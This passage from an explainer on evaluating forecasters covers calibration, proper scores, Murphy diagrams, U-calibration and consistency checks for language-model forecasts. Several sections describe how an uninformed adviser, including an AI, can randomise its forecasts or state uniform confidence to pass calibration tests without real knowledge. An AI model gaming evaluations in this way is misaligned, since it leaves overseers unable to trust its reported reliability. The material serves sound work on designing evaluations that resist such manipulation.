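- *D*, half the number of "75 per cent" days minus the floods on them

A positive total means that the forecast is failing the check. Each day the adviser follows these steps:

1. If *D* is zero or less, say 75 per cent.
2. Otherwise, if *E* is zero or less, say 25 per cent.
3. Otherwise, say 25 per cent with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 75 per cent with probability *E*/(*D* + *E*).

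Suppose *E* is 2 and *D* is 1. The adviser then says 25 per cent with probability 1/3 and 75 per cent with probability 2/3. If a flood comes, there is a 1/3 chance that *E* has risen by 0.5 and a 2/3 chance that *D* has fallen by 0.5. If the day is dry, there is a 1/3 chance that *E* has fallen by 0.5 and a 2/3 chance that *D* has risen by 0.5. The probabilities are chosen so that the expected gain and loss cancel out in either case, when each change is multiplied by the current size of its total.

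The expected value of *E*² + *D*², with negative totals counted as zero, therefore grows by at most 1/4 a day. After 10,000 days it is at most 2,500, so neither total is typically above 50 days, or 0.5% of the record, which is small enough for the adviser to pass despite knowing nothing about rivers.

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster 1999) extends the method to finer forecasts. With ten bins, the adviser can forecast 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent. The adviser chooses a forecast it has never used, or one where the frequency of floods so far falls within the forecast's bin. If there is no such forecast, the lowest bin must have had too many floods, because a frequency can't fall below zero, and the highest must have had too few. So there are two neighbouring bins where the lower has had too many and the higher too few. The adviser picks between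 those two at random, using the same weights as before. In the long run the frequencies lie, on average, within 5 percentage points of the forecasts, and more bins narrow the gap. Foster points out that the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast.

More bins also take longer to balance. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains that the best compromise for this kind of method is a number of bins close to the cube root of the number of forecasts, which makes the total calibration error grow as the number of forecasts to the power 2/3. Leaving constants aside, the average error is then 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. That exponent was the best known for over two decades, until Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered it to about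 0.663. Zhang reports a proof that no method can get it below about 0.544.

If a forecaster knows that each outcome is a fair coin flip, their total calibration error grows only as the square root of the number of forecasts. An ignorant adviser's error can grow faster, which in principle could reveal its ignorance. But this faster growth is a worst-case result, and a river's outcomes aren't chosen to make forecasts fail. On a river with a steady base rate of 10 per cent, an adviser that always says 10 per cent also has error that grows as the square root.

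### Why stricter tests do not help

The council might look for patterns that an ignorant adviser would miss by checking calibration separately on odd and even days, or on days that follow a flood. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that an ignorant adviser can pass these checks too. For any list of rules for choosing which days to check, even one containing every rule that a computer could carry out, there is a randomised method that stays calibrated on the days each rule selects.

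The problem goes beyond calibration. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant adviser can pass every test in a broad class, and Olszewski and Sandroni later enlarged the class. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Whatever process generates the outcomes, an adviser who reports its true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- A rejection depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts the adviser made along the way.
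- The adviser knows the test, or knows the probabilities with which the evaluator will choose among several tests.

Under these conditions, for any δ above zero, an adviser who knows nothing can randomise in a way that passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes. If the test wrongly fails 5 per cent of true experts, the ignorant adviser can keep its own chance of failing barely above 5 per cent. Sandroni's original theorem also required a verdict by a fixed date, but the later version lets the evaluator collect data for any length of time.

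The proof treats the test as a game in which the adviser wins by passing and an opponent, Nature, chooses the outcomes. If Nature must go first and reveal its method, which may be random, the adviser can work out the true probability of each outcome and report it. Anyone who reports the true probabilities passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε.

By the minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter, under certain technical conditions, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. So if the adviser can pass the test when it moves second, it has a randomised strategy that does almost as well when it moves first, whatever Nature does. Nature gains nothing by randomising, because a lottery over processes is itself a process, and the test must also pass an adviser who reports that process correctly.

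### Ways round the theorem, and what they cost

An evaluator can avoid this problem by dropping one of the conditions. It can ask the adviser to commit in advance to the probability it would give after every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that rarely fails an adviser who gives the true probabilities, and that no ignorant adviser can be sure of passing.

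Pomatto's slides illustrate such a test with white and black swans, but dry days and floods work equally well. For each theory, the council finds a number of days *N* so large that the theory gives a probability below ε to *N* dry days in a row followed, sooner or later, by a flood. The council rejects the theory only if this happens, so a true expert has less than an ε chance of failing. Suppose an ignorant adviser draws its theory at random from a finite list. If the river stays dry for longer than the largest *N* on the list and then floods, every theory on the list fails.

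However, the largest *N* could be a million days, and the council can't know in advance how long it must wait. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that this problem is unavoidable, because under any test that rarely rejects the truth, an ignorant adviser can, with high probability, postpone rejection for as many days as it chooses. A full theory is also enormous, since it must give a forecast after every possible history, and 30 days of floods and dry days can unfold in about a billion ways. Theories are easier to examine with an AI adviser than with a human one, because an evaluator can save a copy of the AI and ask for its forecasts after many invented histories.

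Comparing several advisers is more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking calibration on each combination of forecasts. If one adviser says 40 per cent and another says 30 per cent on the same days, the frequency of floods on those days can't match both. A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, a false expert fails for all but a small set of possible processes, where "small" is meant in the topological sense.

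Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a different comparison in 2008. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities that each adviser gave to what happened, and prefers the adviser with the larger product. This is equivalent to comparing total logarithmic scores. Suppose one adviser says 80 per cent each day for 50 days, another says 50 per cent, and the event happens on 40 of those days. The first adviser's product is about 15,000 times larger. Feinberg and Stewart note that this test, unlike theirs, has a fixed limit on the time it needs, but that it offers no protection when all the advisers are ignorant.

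In that case, a stricter form of cross-calibration lets at most one false expert pass, except on a small set of sequences, but it also fails some true experts. The test assumes that the advisers randomise independently, because false experts who coordinate can pass together. That assumption is doubtful for two copies of the same model, or for two models with similar training.

The evaluator can also exploit limits on the adviser's computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test that Fortnow and Vohra published in 2009, which reads the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors. The adviser fails if the factors are correct and it did not give them a high probability. An adviser who knows the process behind the outcomes can pass, but an ignorant one would have to factor large numbers, which computer scientists assume to be very hard. The test is quick to run, but it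 does not suit forecasts about something like a river, whose outcomes do not encode numbers and their factors. Limits on computing power also do not stop an ignorant adviser from passing the ordinary calibration check, because Foster's method for passing it needs very little computation.

### How far this threatens real evaluations

The easiest condition for an evaluator to give up is the promise to pass every true expert. The council does not need an expert who knows that the chance of a flood is 10 per cent every day, because it already has the base rate. It can reject any adviser who does not beat that rate.

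*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows how an adviser can game a test that it passes if its forecasts made the actual record more probable than a benchmark did, by any margin. If each of ten days is either flooded or dry, there are 1,024 possible records. The adviser picks one at random, copies the benchmark, and adjusts the forecasts so that the chosen record becomes impossible. Every other record then becomes slightly more probable than under the benchmark, so the adviser fails only if the record it ruled out occurs. Whichever record occurs, its chance of passing is at least 1,023 in 1,024.

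But if the benchmark is 50 per cent every day, the adviser's forecasts make each remaining record only 1.001 times as probable as the benchmark does. The council can instead require them to make the record at least 20 times as probable. When the benchmark's probabilities are correct, no adviser, however it randomises, has more than a 1 in 20 chance of meeting that requirement. This rules out the strategy that the theorem would otherwise allow, one guaranteed to pass on every sequence.

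The baseline also has to be good. If the river floods mostly in March, an adviser that knows only the calendar will beat a year-round average. Beating even a good baseline doesn't show that an adviser knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra point out that proper scores are suited to comparing forecasters rather than validating one alone, because the best achievable score depends on the unknown process that generates the outcomes. The council can tell that a score of 0.07 is better than 0.09, but not whether another adviser could have scored 0.03.

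For language models, a more ordinary danger than deliberate randomising is that a developer reports only calibration error. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered 63 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. A model with the same accuracy could reduce that error to zero by stating 63 per cent confidence in every answer, whether it knew the answer or was guessing. Evaluators should therefore also check whether models give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

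## Comparing advisers when the users' stakes are unknown

Suppose the council has two advisers, both perfectly calibrated and both better informed than someone who knows only the base rate. Over the same 100 days, 10 of which have floods, they make these forecasts.

| Adviser | Forecast | Days | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| A | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| B | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6.25% | 96 | 6 |

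A can pick out 60 safe days, and B can recognise four of the floods in advance. B has the better Brier score, 0.056 against 0.075, so a council that looked only at that score would choose B.

But not every household does better with B. Suppose a household loses 1 by evacuating and 10 by being caught in a flood, so it evacuates whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. With A it evacuates on 40 days and is never caught in a flood. With B it evacuates on 4 days and is caught in six floods. Another household keeps nothing valuable on the ground floor, so it loses only 2 if caught. It evacuates only when the chance of a flood is above 50 per cent, which never happens with A.

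| Cost of being caught | Decision threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40 | 4 + 60 = 64 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

The Brier score is value-neutral, but its ranking of advisers suits the second household and not the first, because every proper score contains an assumption about how users' thresholds are distributed.

### Every proper score is an average over thresholds

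Consider a household with threshold θ, and measure its losses in units of what being caught costs it. Evacuating then costs θ. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, the household loses θ if it evacuates and the day stays dry. If it stays and the flood comes, it loses 1 − θ, because it suffers the flood but has saved the cost of leaving. For a forecast *p*, its loss is therefore

*S*θ(*p*, dry) = θ if *p* > θ, and 0 otherwise

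*S*θ(*p*, flood) = 1 − θ if *p* ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues call this an elementary score in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). It is proper because a household that acts on the true probability can't expect to do better by acting on a different one.

Now imagine many households whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is *p* and the day stays dry, those with thresholds below *p* have evacuated for nothing, and the average loss is

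∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = *p*²/2.

If the flood comes, those with thresholds of *p* or more are still at home, and the average loss is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − *p*)²/2.

Doubling these gives *p*² and (1 − *p*)², which is the Brier score. An evaluator who ranks advisers by the Brier score therefore ranks them by how well they serve a population in which every threshold is equally common.

Every other proper score for a yes-or-no event has the same form, apart from technical conditions, but with different weights on the thresholds:

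*S*(*p*, *o*) = ∫₀¹ *S*θ(*p*, *o*) *w*(θ) dθ.

Ehm and colleagues trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The result follows from the convex curve *G* that describes a proper score. If the flood comes, an adviser who reported *p* instead of 1 loses *G*(1) − *G*(*p*) − (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*). By Taylor's theorem this equals the integral of (1 − θ)*G*″(θ) from *p* to 1, so the weight on each threshold θ is *G*″(θ). The same steps work for a dry day. A corner in the curve puts positive weight on a single threshold.

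The Brier score has a curvature of 2 at every threshold. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(θ(1 − θ)) at threshold θ, which is 4 at 50 per cent, 11 at 10 per cent and 101 at 1 per cent. The logarithmic score therefore gives far more weight to users who act on very small risks, or who wait until they are almost certain. This nearly cancels B's lead, with average logarithmic scores of 0.225 for A and 0.224 for B. If the council kept the Brier score's weight of 2 for thresholds up to 20 per cent and gave no weight to the rest, A would win by 0.012 to 0.018.

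A value-neutral score has to give the thresholds θ and 1 − θ the same weight. This assumption is odd for floods, because a household that leaves only at a 90 per cent chance of a flood counts as much as one that leaves at 10 per cent. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that the right score depends on the decisions people expect to face and will usually differ between questions.

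The same scheme covers users with more than two options. A household might lay sandbags when the forecast chance of flooding is above 5 per cent and evacuate when it is above 20 per cent, which gives it two thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a user picks the best action for each forecast, the user's losses form a proper score, whatever the actions and utilities.

### Plotting the score at every threshold

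Instead of choosing weights, the evaluator can report the elementary score at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues call the resulting plot a Murphy diagram. To draw one, the council does the following:

1. Choose a threshold θ. Count the false alarms, which are dry days with a forecast above θ, and the misses, which are floods with a forecast of θ or less.
2. Multiply the false alarms by θ and the misses by 1 − θ, add the two, and divide by the number of days.
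3. Repeat for every threshold and plot the results.

The counts change only at probabilities that the adviser used, so each curve is made of straight segments and the council needs to check only a finite number of points.

| Threshold | A | B | Always says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 16.7% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 25% | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
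| 50% | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

A's curve rises in a straight line to 0.075 at a threshold of 25 per cent, then falls to zero at 100 per cent. B's curve has the same shape but peaks at 0.056, at a threshold of 6.25 per cent. Each adviser's Brier score is twice the area under its curve.

One adviser dominates another if its curve is never higher than the other's and is lower somewhere. Every user then does at least as well with the first adviser, which also does at least as well on every proper score. A and B both dominate the adviser who always says 10 per cent, but neither dominates the other because their curves cross at a threshold of one in six.

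The curves are estimates, so luck affects them. B's lead at high thresholds comes from only four days. When Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, they plotted the difference between the curves with a 95 per cent confidence band at each threshold. An evaluator who looks at many thresholds will still find some apparent differences by chance. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to forecasts of large financial losses, shows how to formally test for dominance over the whole range.

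Publishing the whole curve also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the threshold at which its adviser looks best. If the council scores only thresholds up to 20 per cent, an adviser that estimates a 95 per cent chance of flooding can report 21 per cent without lowering its score. If every threshold carries some weight, that misreport lowers the adviser's expected score.

### Greater informativeness in Blackwell's sense

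In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell defined one source of information as more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their utility function, does at least as well with the first as with the second. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives the standard test for two calibrated advisers. The test uses the share of days on which an adviser's forecast was *p* or lower, plotted against the probability *p*. For each adviser, *C*(*t*) is the area under this plot from 0 to *t*. One adviser is more informative than the other exactly when its *C*(*t*) is at least as large for every *t*.

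For A, *C*(*t*) is 0.6*t* up to 25 per cent and *t* − 0.1 after that. For B, it is zero up to 6.25 per cent and 0.96*t* − 0.06 after that. A is ahead at 10 per cent, by 0.060 to 0.036, and B is ahead at 50 per cent, by 0.42 to 0.40. These curves also cross at one in six, because for calibrated advisers the difference between them is minus the difference between the Murphy curves. Unlike these curves, the Murphy diagram also works for miscalibrated advisers, since it measures what users lose by taking each forecast at face value.

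A miscalibrated adviser can even be a better choice than a calibrated one, whatever the user's stakes. In an example from Feng and colleagues, it rains on half of all days, and a calibrated forecaster always says 50 per cent. A miscalibrated one correctly says 0 or 100 per cent on 99 per cent of days, and on the rest says 49 per cent when it should say 51, or the reverse. No user does worse with the miscalibrated forecaster, and most do much better.

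They also measure an informativeness gap, which is the largest advantage one adviser could give a user over another in any decision problem where, for any given action, the user's payoff varies by at most 1 between outcomes. For calibrated advisers, it is twice the largest amount by which one adviser's *C*(*t*) exceeds the other's. A's gap over B is 0.075 and B's over A is 0.06, so A has the larger maximum advantage despite its worse Brier score. On this scale, the user who gains most from A is a household for which being caught costs 16. It pays 40 with A and 100 with B.

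Feng and colleagues tried the measure on four language models forecasting weather and Bitcoin prices. In most comparisons, one model was at least as useful as the other for every user, within a very small tolerance. They also tested six common recalibration methods, several of which often reduced calibration error while making the forecasts less useful for some decisions.

### What to do when the curves cross

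*Murphy Diagrams* concedes that an inconclusive comparison is a drawback when somebody has to choose. The council may not have to choose, because crossing curves indicate that each adviser knows something the other does not. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that if one forecaster has all of another's information and more, and both make perfect use of their information, the better-informed one does at least as well on every proper score.

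The council can therefore combine the two forecasts. It uses A's on the 60 days when A gives 0 per cent and B's on the 4 days when B gives 100 per cent. On the other 36 days, A gives 25 per cent and B gives 6.25 per cent. It flooded on six of those days, so the combined forecast for them is one in six.

| Adviser | Cost if being caught costs 10 | Cost if being caught costs 2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
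| A | 40 | 20 | 0.075 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 0.056 |
| Combined | 40 | 16 | 0.050 |

The combined forecast matches the better of the two advisers at every threshold. But the council worked out the one-in-six figure from the same 100 days, so it should test the combination on new days.

If the evaluator can't combine the forecasts, it can publish both and let each household follow the adviser that suits its threshold. If it has to pick one, it only needs to know whether being caught is more than six times as bad for its users as evacuating.

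### Why acting on calibrated forecasts is safe

A council with only one adviser instead wants to know whether households can act on the forecasts, without asking what each has at stake. They can if the adviser is calibrated, which means, for example, that floods occur on a quarter of the days with a forecast of 25 per cent. If a household takes the same action on all those days, the best choice is the action that is best for a 25 per cent risk.

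*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two guarantees, "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that a user's average loss matches what the forecasts implied. A household that follows B and loses 10 when caught in a flood should expect to lose 4 from evacuating and 96 × 0.0625 × 10 = 60 from floods, and its actual loss was the same total, 64. No regrets means that no other fixed way of responding to the same forecasts would have led to a smaller loss. If the household had also evacuated on the 6.25 per cent days, it would have lost 100.

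A user who trusts a nearly calibrated adviser can't do much worse than by acting on the base rate every day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any user whose utilities lie between −1 and 1, the total shortfall, called regret, is at most four times the adviser's total calibration error.

An adviser who always says 10 per cent also gives both guarantees, so safe advice can still be useless. The guarantees also assume that a user's stakes are the same every day. Suppose a riverside campsite is full on 16 of the 96 days to which B gives 6.25 per cent, and four of the six floods come on those 16 days. B is still calibrated overall, but the owner would expect one flood on the busy days and get four. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) shows that forecasts predict a user's total utility correctly if they are calibrated on each set of events with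 equal stakes.

The council can check calibration separately on busy and quiet days without deciding how much worse a flood is on a busy one. It only needs to know which days belong in each group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes multicalibration, a more general requirement that forecasts be calibrated within each of many groups.

### U-calibration

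A miscalibrated adviser can harm users even if it gets a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it floods on half of all days. Over 100 days, an adviser always puts the chance of a flood at 0 or 100 per cent, and is right on 40 of the 50 flood days and 40 of the 50 dry days. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always forecasting the base rate of 50 per cent.

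A household might lose 1 each time it evacuates and 10 each time a flood catches it at home. If it acts on the base rate, it evacuates on all 100 days and loses 100. If it trusts the adviser, it evacuates on 50 days but is at home for 10 floods, so it loses 150. A Murphy diagram shows that this adviser helps users with thresholds between 20 and 80 per cent and harms the rest. Changing the score does not solve the problem, because for any bounded proper score, some forecasts do as well as the base rate on that score but leave some user with regret that grows in proportion to the number of days.

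Their alternative is U-calibration error, the largest total regret on any proper score whose values lie between −1 and 1:

U-calibration error = max over *S* of Σₜ [*S*(*p*ₜ, *o*ₜ) − *S*(*f*, *o*ₜ)]

where *S* is a penalty, *p*ₜ and *o*ₜ are the forecast and outcome on day *t*, and *f* is the base rate. If this grows more slowly than the number of days, every user's average regret shrinks towards zero, and the reverse also holds. The evaluator does not have to try every score. It can find the threshold at which the adviser's Murphy curve is highest above the base rate's. Twice that gap, multiplied by the number of days, is at least half the U-calibration error and never more than all of it.

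An adviser can limit this error's growth to the square root of the number of days, on any sequence of outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues' method starts from the share of past days that flooded and draws a forecast at random from near it. It sets the spread of the draw so that a user with any threshold acts exactly as often as they would under Hedge, a standard learning method that favours whichever action has worked best so far. Ignoring constants, total regret after 10,000 days is about 100, compared with up to about 460 under the classic calibration methods, whose error grows as the number of days to the power 2/3.

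This method uses only the past frequency of floods, so an adviser with no other information about the river can achieve a low U-calibration error. A low error shows that users lose little by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate. An evaluator can show that users gain only if the adviser's Murphy curve lies below the base rate's.

### Relabelled forecasts and rival models

A U-calibrated adviser may still be miscalibrated, in which case some user could do better by reading its forecasts differently. One adviser in the previous section said 50 per cent on 20 days, of which 8 flooded. A household that loses 1 by evacuating and slightly more than 2 by being caught in a flood would evacuate on all 20 days and lose 20 in total. If it had read "50 per cent" as "40 per cent", it would have stayed and lost just over 16.

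In 2024 Hu and Wu gave the name "calibration decision loss" to the largest improvement any user could get from any relabelling of the forecasts. Gopalan and Hu's survey reports that an adviser can keep this loss growing at close to the square root of the number of forecasts, which is impossible for calibration error.

This loss is harder to measure from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that, in general, no finite number of days is enough. An adviser may never repeat a forecast exactly, so a user who could relabel each one separately could fit any record perfectly, and the evaluator could not tell a real pattern from luck. Requiring the relabelling to preserve the order of the forecasts makes it possible to estimate the loss efficiently, but requiring only that similar forecasts get similar new labels does not help.

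This restriction matches a common repair method called pool adjacent violators. The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever floods were less frequent in the group with the higher forecast. It then replaces each forecast with the flood frequency of its group. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this one relabelling is nearly as good, for every user, as the best order-preserving relabelling for that user.

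Another approach is to use smooth calibration error, which changes little when forecasts change slightly and is easy to estimate. But a low value does not protect users by itself. Suppose an adviser says 49.9 per cent before every flood and 50.1 per cent before every dry day. Its smooth calibration error is tiny, yet a household with a threshold of 50 per cent makes the wrong choice every day. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them limits the harm. With noise of a few percentage points, the household would be right about half the time. The right amount of noise is about the square root of the smooth calibration error, and users' possible regret is then of the same order.

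A council might also want to know whether a rival model would have served some users better. Omniprediction means making one set of forecasts that serves every user nearly as well as the best model for that user in some chosen class.

| Measure | The user's alternative |
|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Act on the base rate every day |
| Calibration decision loss | Relabel the adviser's forecasts in the way that suits this user best |
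| Omniprediction error | Act on whichever model in a chosen class suits this user best |

In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) work out how much data this takes. If the class includes every possible model, the adviser has to learn the true probability in every situation. When the forecasts depend on ten measurements, such as rainfall and soil moisture, halving the error can require about 4,000 times as much data. With a class of limited complexity, halving the error takes about four times as much data, the same as for a model built for one user, so serving every user takes little more data than serving one.

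The original way to achieve omniprediction, through multicalibration, needs more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that its error can't shrink faster than the number of observations to the power −2/5, so halving the error takes nearly six times as much data. They also give a method that achieves the better rate without randomising.

### More than two outcomes

Much of this becomes harder when the question has more than two answers. Suppose the river can stay in its banks, flood slightly or flood badly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the council would not protect users by checking the forecasts for each outcome separately. The table adapts their example, which repeats every nine days.

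| Days | Dry | Minor flood | Major flood | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Dry |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | Dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Minor flood |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Minor flood |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Major flood |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Major flood |

The forecasts for each outcome are perfectly calibrated. For example, the adviser gives dry weather a probability of 2/3 on three days, and two of them are dry. Suppose that laying sandbags leaves a household 2 worse off on a dry day, 3 better off in a minor flood and 5 better off in a major one. If the household used the base rate of one third for each outcome, it would lay sandbags every day. If it follows the adviser, it skips them only when the forecast is 2/3 dry and 1/3 minor flood, because the expected benefit of laying them is then −2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = −1/3. A minor flood comes on every such day, so following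 the adviser leaves the household 3 worse off every nine days than using the base rate.

The evaluator also can no longer use a single curve. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, under mild conditions, no family of elementary scores with a finite number of parameters can generate all the others. A computer can still calculate the U-calibration error of a given record efficiently. One forecasting method also limits any given user's expected regret to roughly the number of outcomes times the square root of the number of days. With ten outcomes and a million days, that is about 0.01 a day, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.28 for the equivalent guarantee for full calibration.

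*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) reports that the data needed to check calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, which makes the check impractical when there are many. A less demanding check is whether forecasts correctly predict losses for every user who chooses between just two actions, but the computation required also grows exponentially.

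One proposal is to check the forecasts against one utility function at a time. For each forecast, the evaluator calculates the utility the user should expect and compares it with what the user gets. The evaluator then looks for the range of expected utilities in which the two differ most, weighting the difference by how often forecasts fall in that range. This needs far less data, and the evaluator can repeat it for any user who brings a utility function. But when the class of users is large, the evaluator can't find the worst-served user in advance. The check also tests only whether users get roughly what they should expect from following the forecasts. Even when the forecasts pass, a user might have done better by responding to them differently.

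## Checking consistency when no outcome is known yet

The council can't wait until 2080 to check its adviser's rainfall forecast for that year, but it can compare the adviser's answers with one another. Suppose the adviser gives a 40 per cent chance that the valley will get more than 1,000 millimetres of rain in 2080 and, in a separate conversation, a 50 per cent chance that it will get more than 1,200. Any year with more than 1,200 millimetres also has more than 1,000, so at least one answer is wrong, although the council can't tell which.

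### Asking linked questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this kind of test for AI systems whose answers people can't check directly. The council would carry it out as follows:

1. Write a question about an event that matters, such as "Will the valley get more than 1,000 millimetres of rain in 2080?"
2. Write further questions whose probabilities must stand in a known relation to the first. They could be about the opposite event, a narrower event, or the same event in different words.
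3. Ask each question in a new session, so that the adviser can't see its earlier answers and adjust the later ones to fit.
4. Measure how far the answers break the rules of probability, allowing for small random differences between runs.

A language model can write thousands of linked questions, but the links have to be exact. "Will 2080 be wetter than 2026?" and "Will 2080 be drier than 2026?" both have the answer no if the two years have the same rainfall, so they are not exact opposites. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write linked questions and another to vet them. They read 150 of the approved sets themselves and found no faulty links.

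### De Finetti's theorem and the sure loss

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how to measure a contradiction between forecasts by treating the forecasts as betting prices. An adviser that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should be willing to pay or accept 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens.

Suppose the adviser gives 60 per cent to "more than 1,000 millimetres" and also 60 per cent to "1,000 millimetres or less". A bettor sells it half of a £1 ticket on each, at 30p per half, so the adviser pays 60p in total. Exactly one half pays out, returning 50p, so the adviser loses 10p whatever the weather, or 0.1 per unit staked.

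De Finetti's theorem covers any finite set of events. A bettor can guarantee a profit against the stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution agrees with all of them. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a test of language models. List the possible outcomes finely enough that each one settles every question. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't, let *p*ᵢ be the adviser's forecast for event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. The sure loss is

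*L*(*p*) = max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], subject to Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor picks the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. Without the limit on stakes, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. Choosing the stakes is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly, although the number of outcomes can double with each unrelated question.

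Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the minimax theorem to show what the number means. The bettor gains nothing by moving first, so imagine that someone defending the adviser begins by naming a probability distribution π. The bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where the adviser's forecast is furthest from π. The sure loss is therefore

*L*(*p*) = min over π of [max over *i* of |Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼπⱼ − *p*ᵢ|],

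which is the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to move most. It is zero exactly when some distribution fits every answer, as de Finetti's theorem requires. In the rainfall example, the nearest consistent pair is 50 and 50, so each forecast has to move by 0.1.

The linear program tests every constraint that the rules of probability place on answers to the questions asked. If an adviser's sure loss is zero, no other consistency check on the same answers can find an inconsistency.

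The sure loss is the same for every ten-point gap. It is 0.05 for an adviser that gives an event and its opposite 50 and 60 per cent, and also for one that gives them 89 and 1 per cent. The second mistake can matter more, because a risk put at 1 per cent may really be 11 per cent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an arbitrage metric. A trader replaces the adviser's forecasts with others and earns the resulting improvement in the logarithmic score. The metric is the largest improvement the trader can guarantee.

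If the adviser gives both events a 60 per cent chance, the trader changes both to 50. The trader loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the event that happens and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the one that doesn't, so the trader is sure to make a profit of 0.041. The metric is about 0.010 for answers of 50 and 60 per cent, and 0.057 for answers of 89 and 1 per cent. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure.

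### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on questions about events years ahead. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. For a question and its opposite, a contradiction is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent.

| Check | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5 | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
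|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions between answers to reworded questions.

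A highly skilled system can still give contradictory evaluations. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero.

To test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues used questions with known answers that came after the models' training data. Some questions came from forecasting platforms, and they generated the others from news articles. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models and compared the arbitrage metric with the Brier score. In the table, a high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether an adviser would pass by answering 50 per cent to every question.

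| Check | Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Does always saying 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
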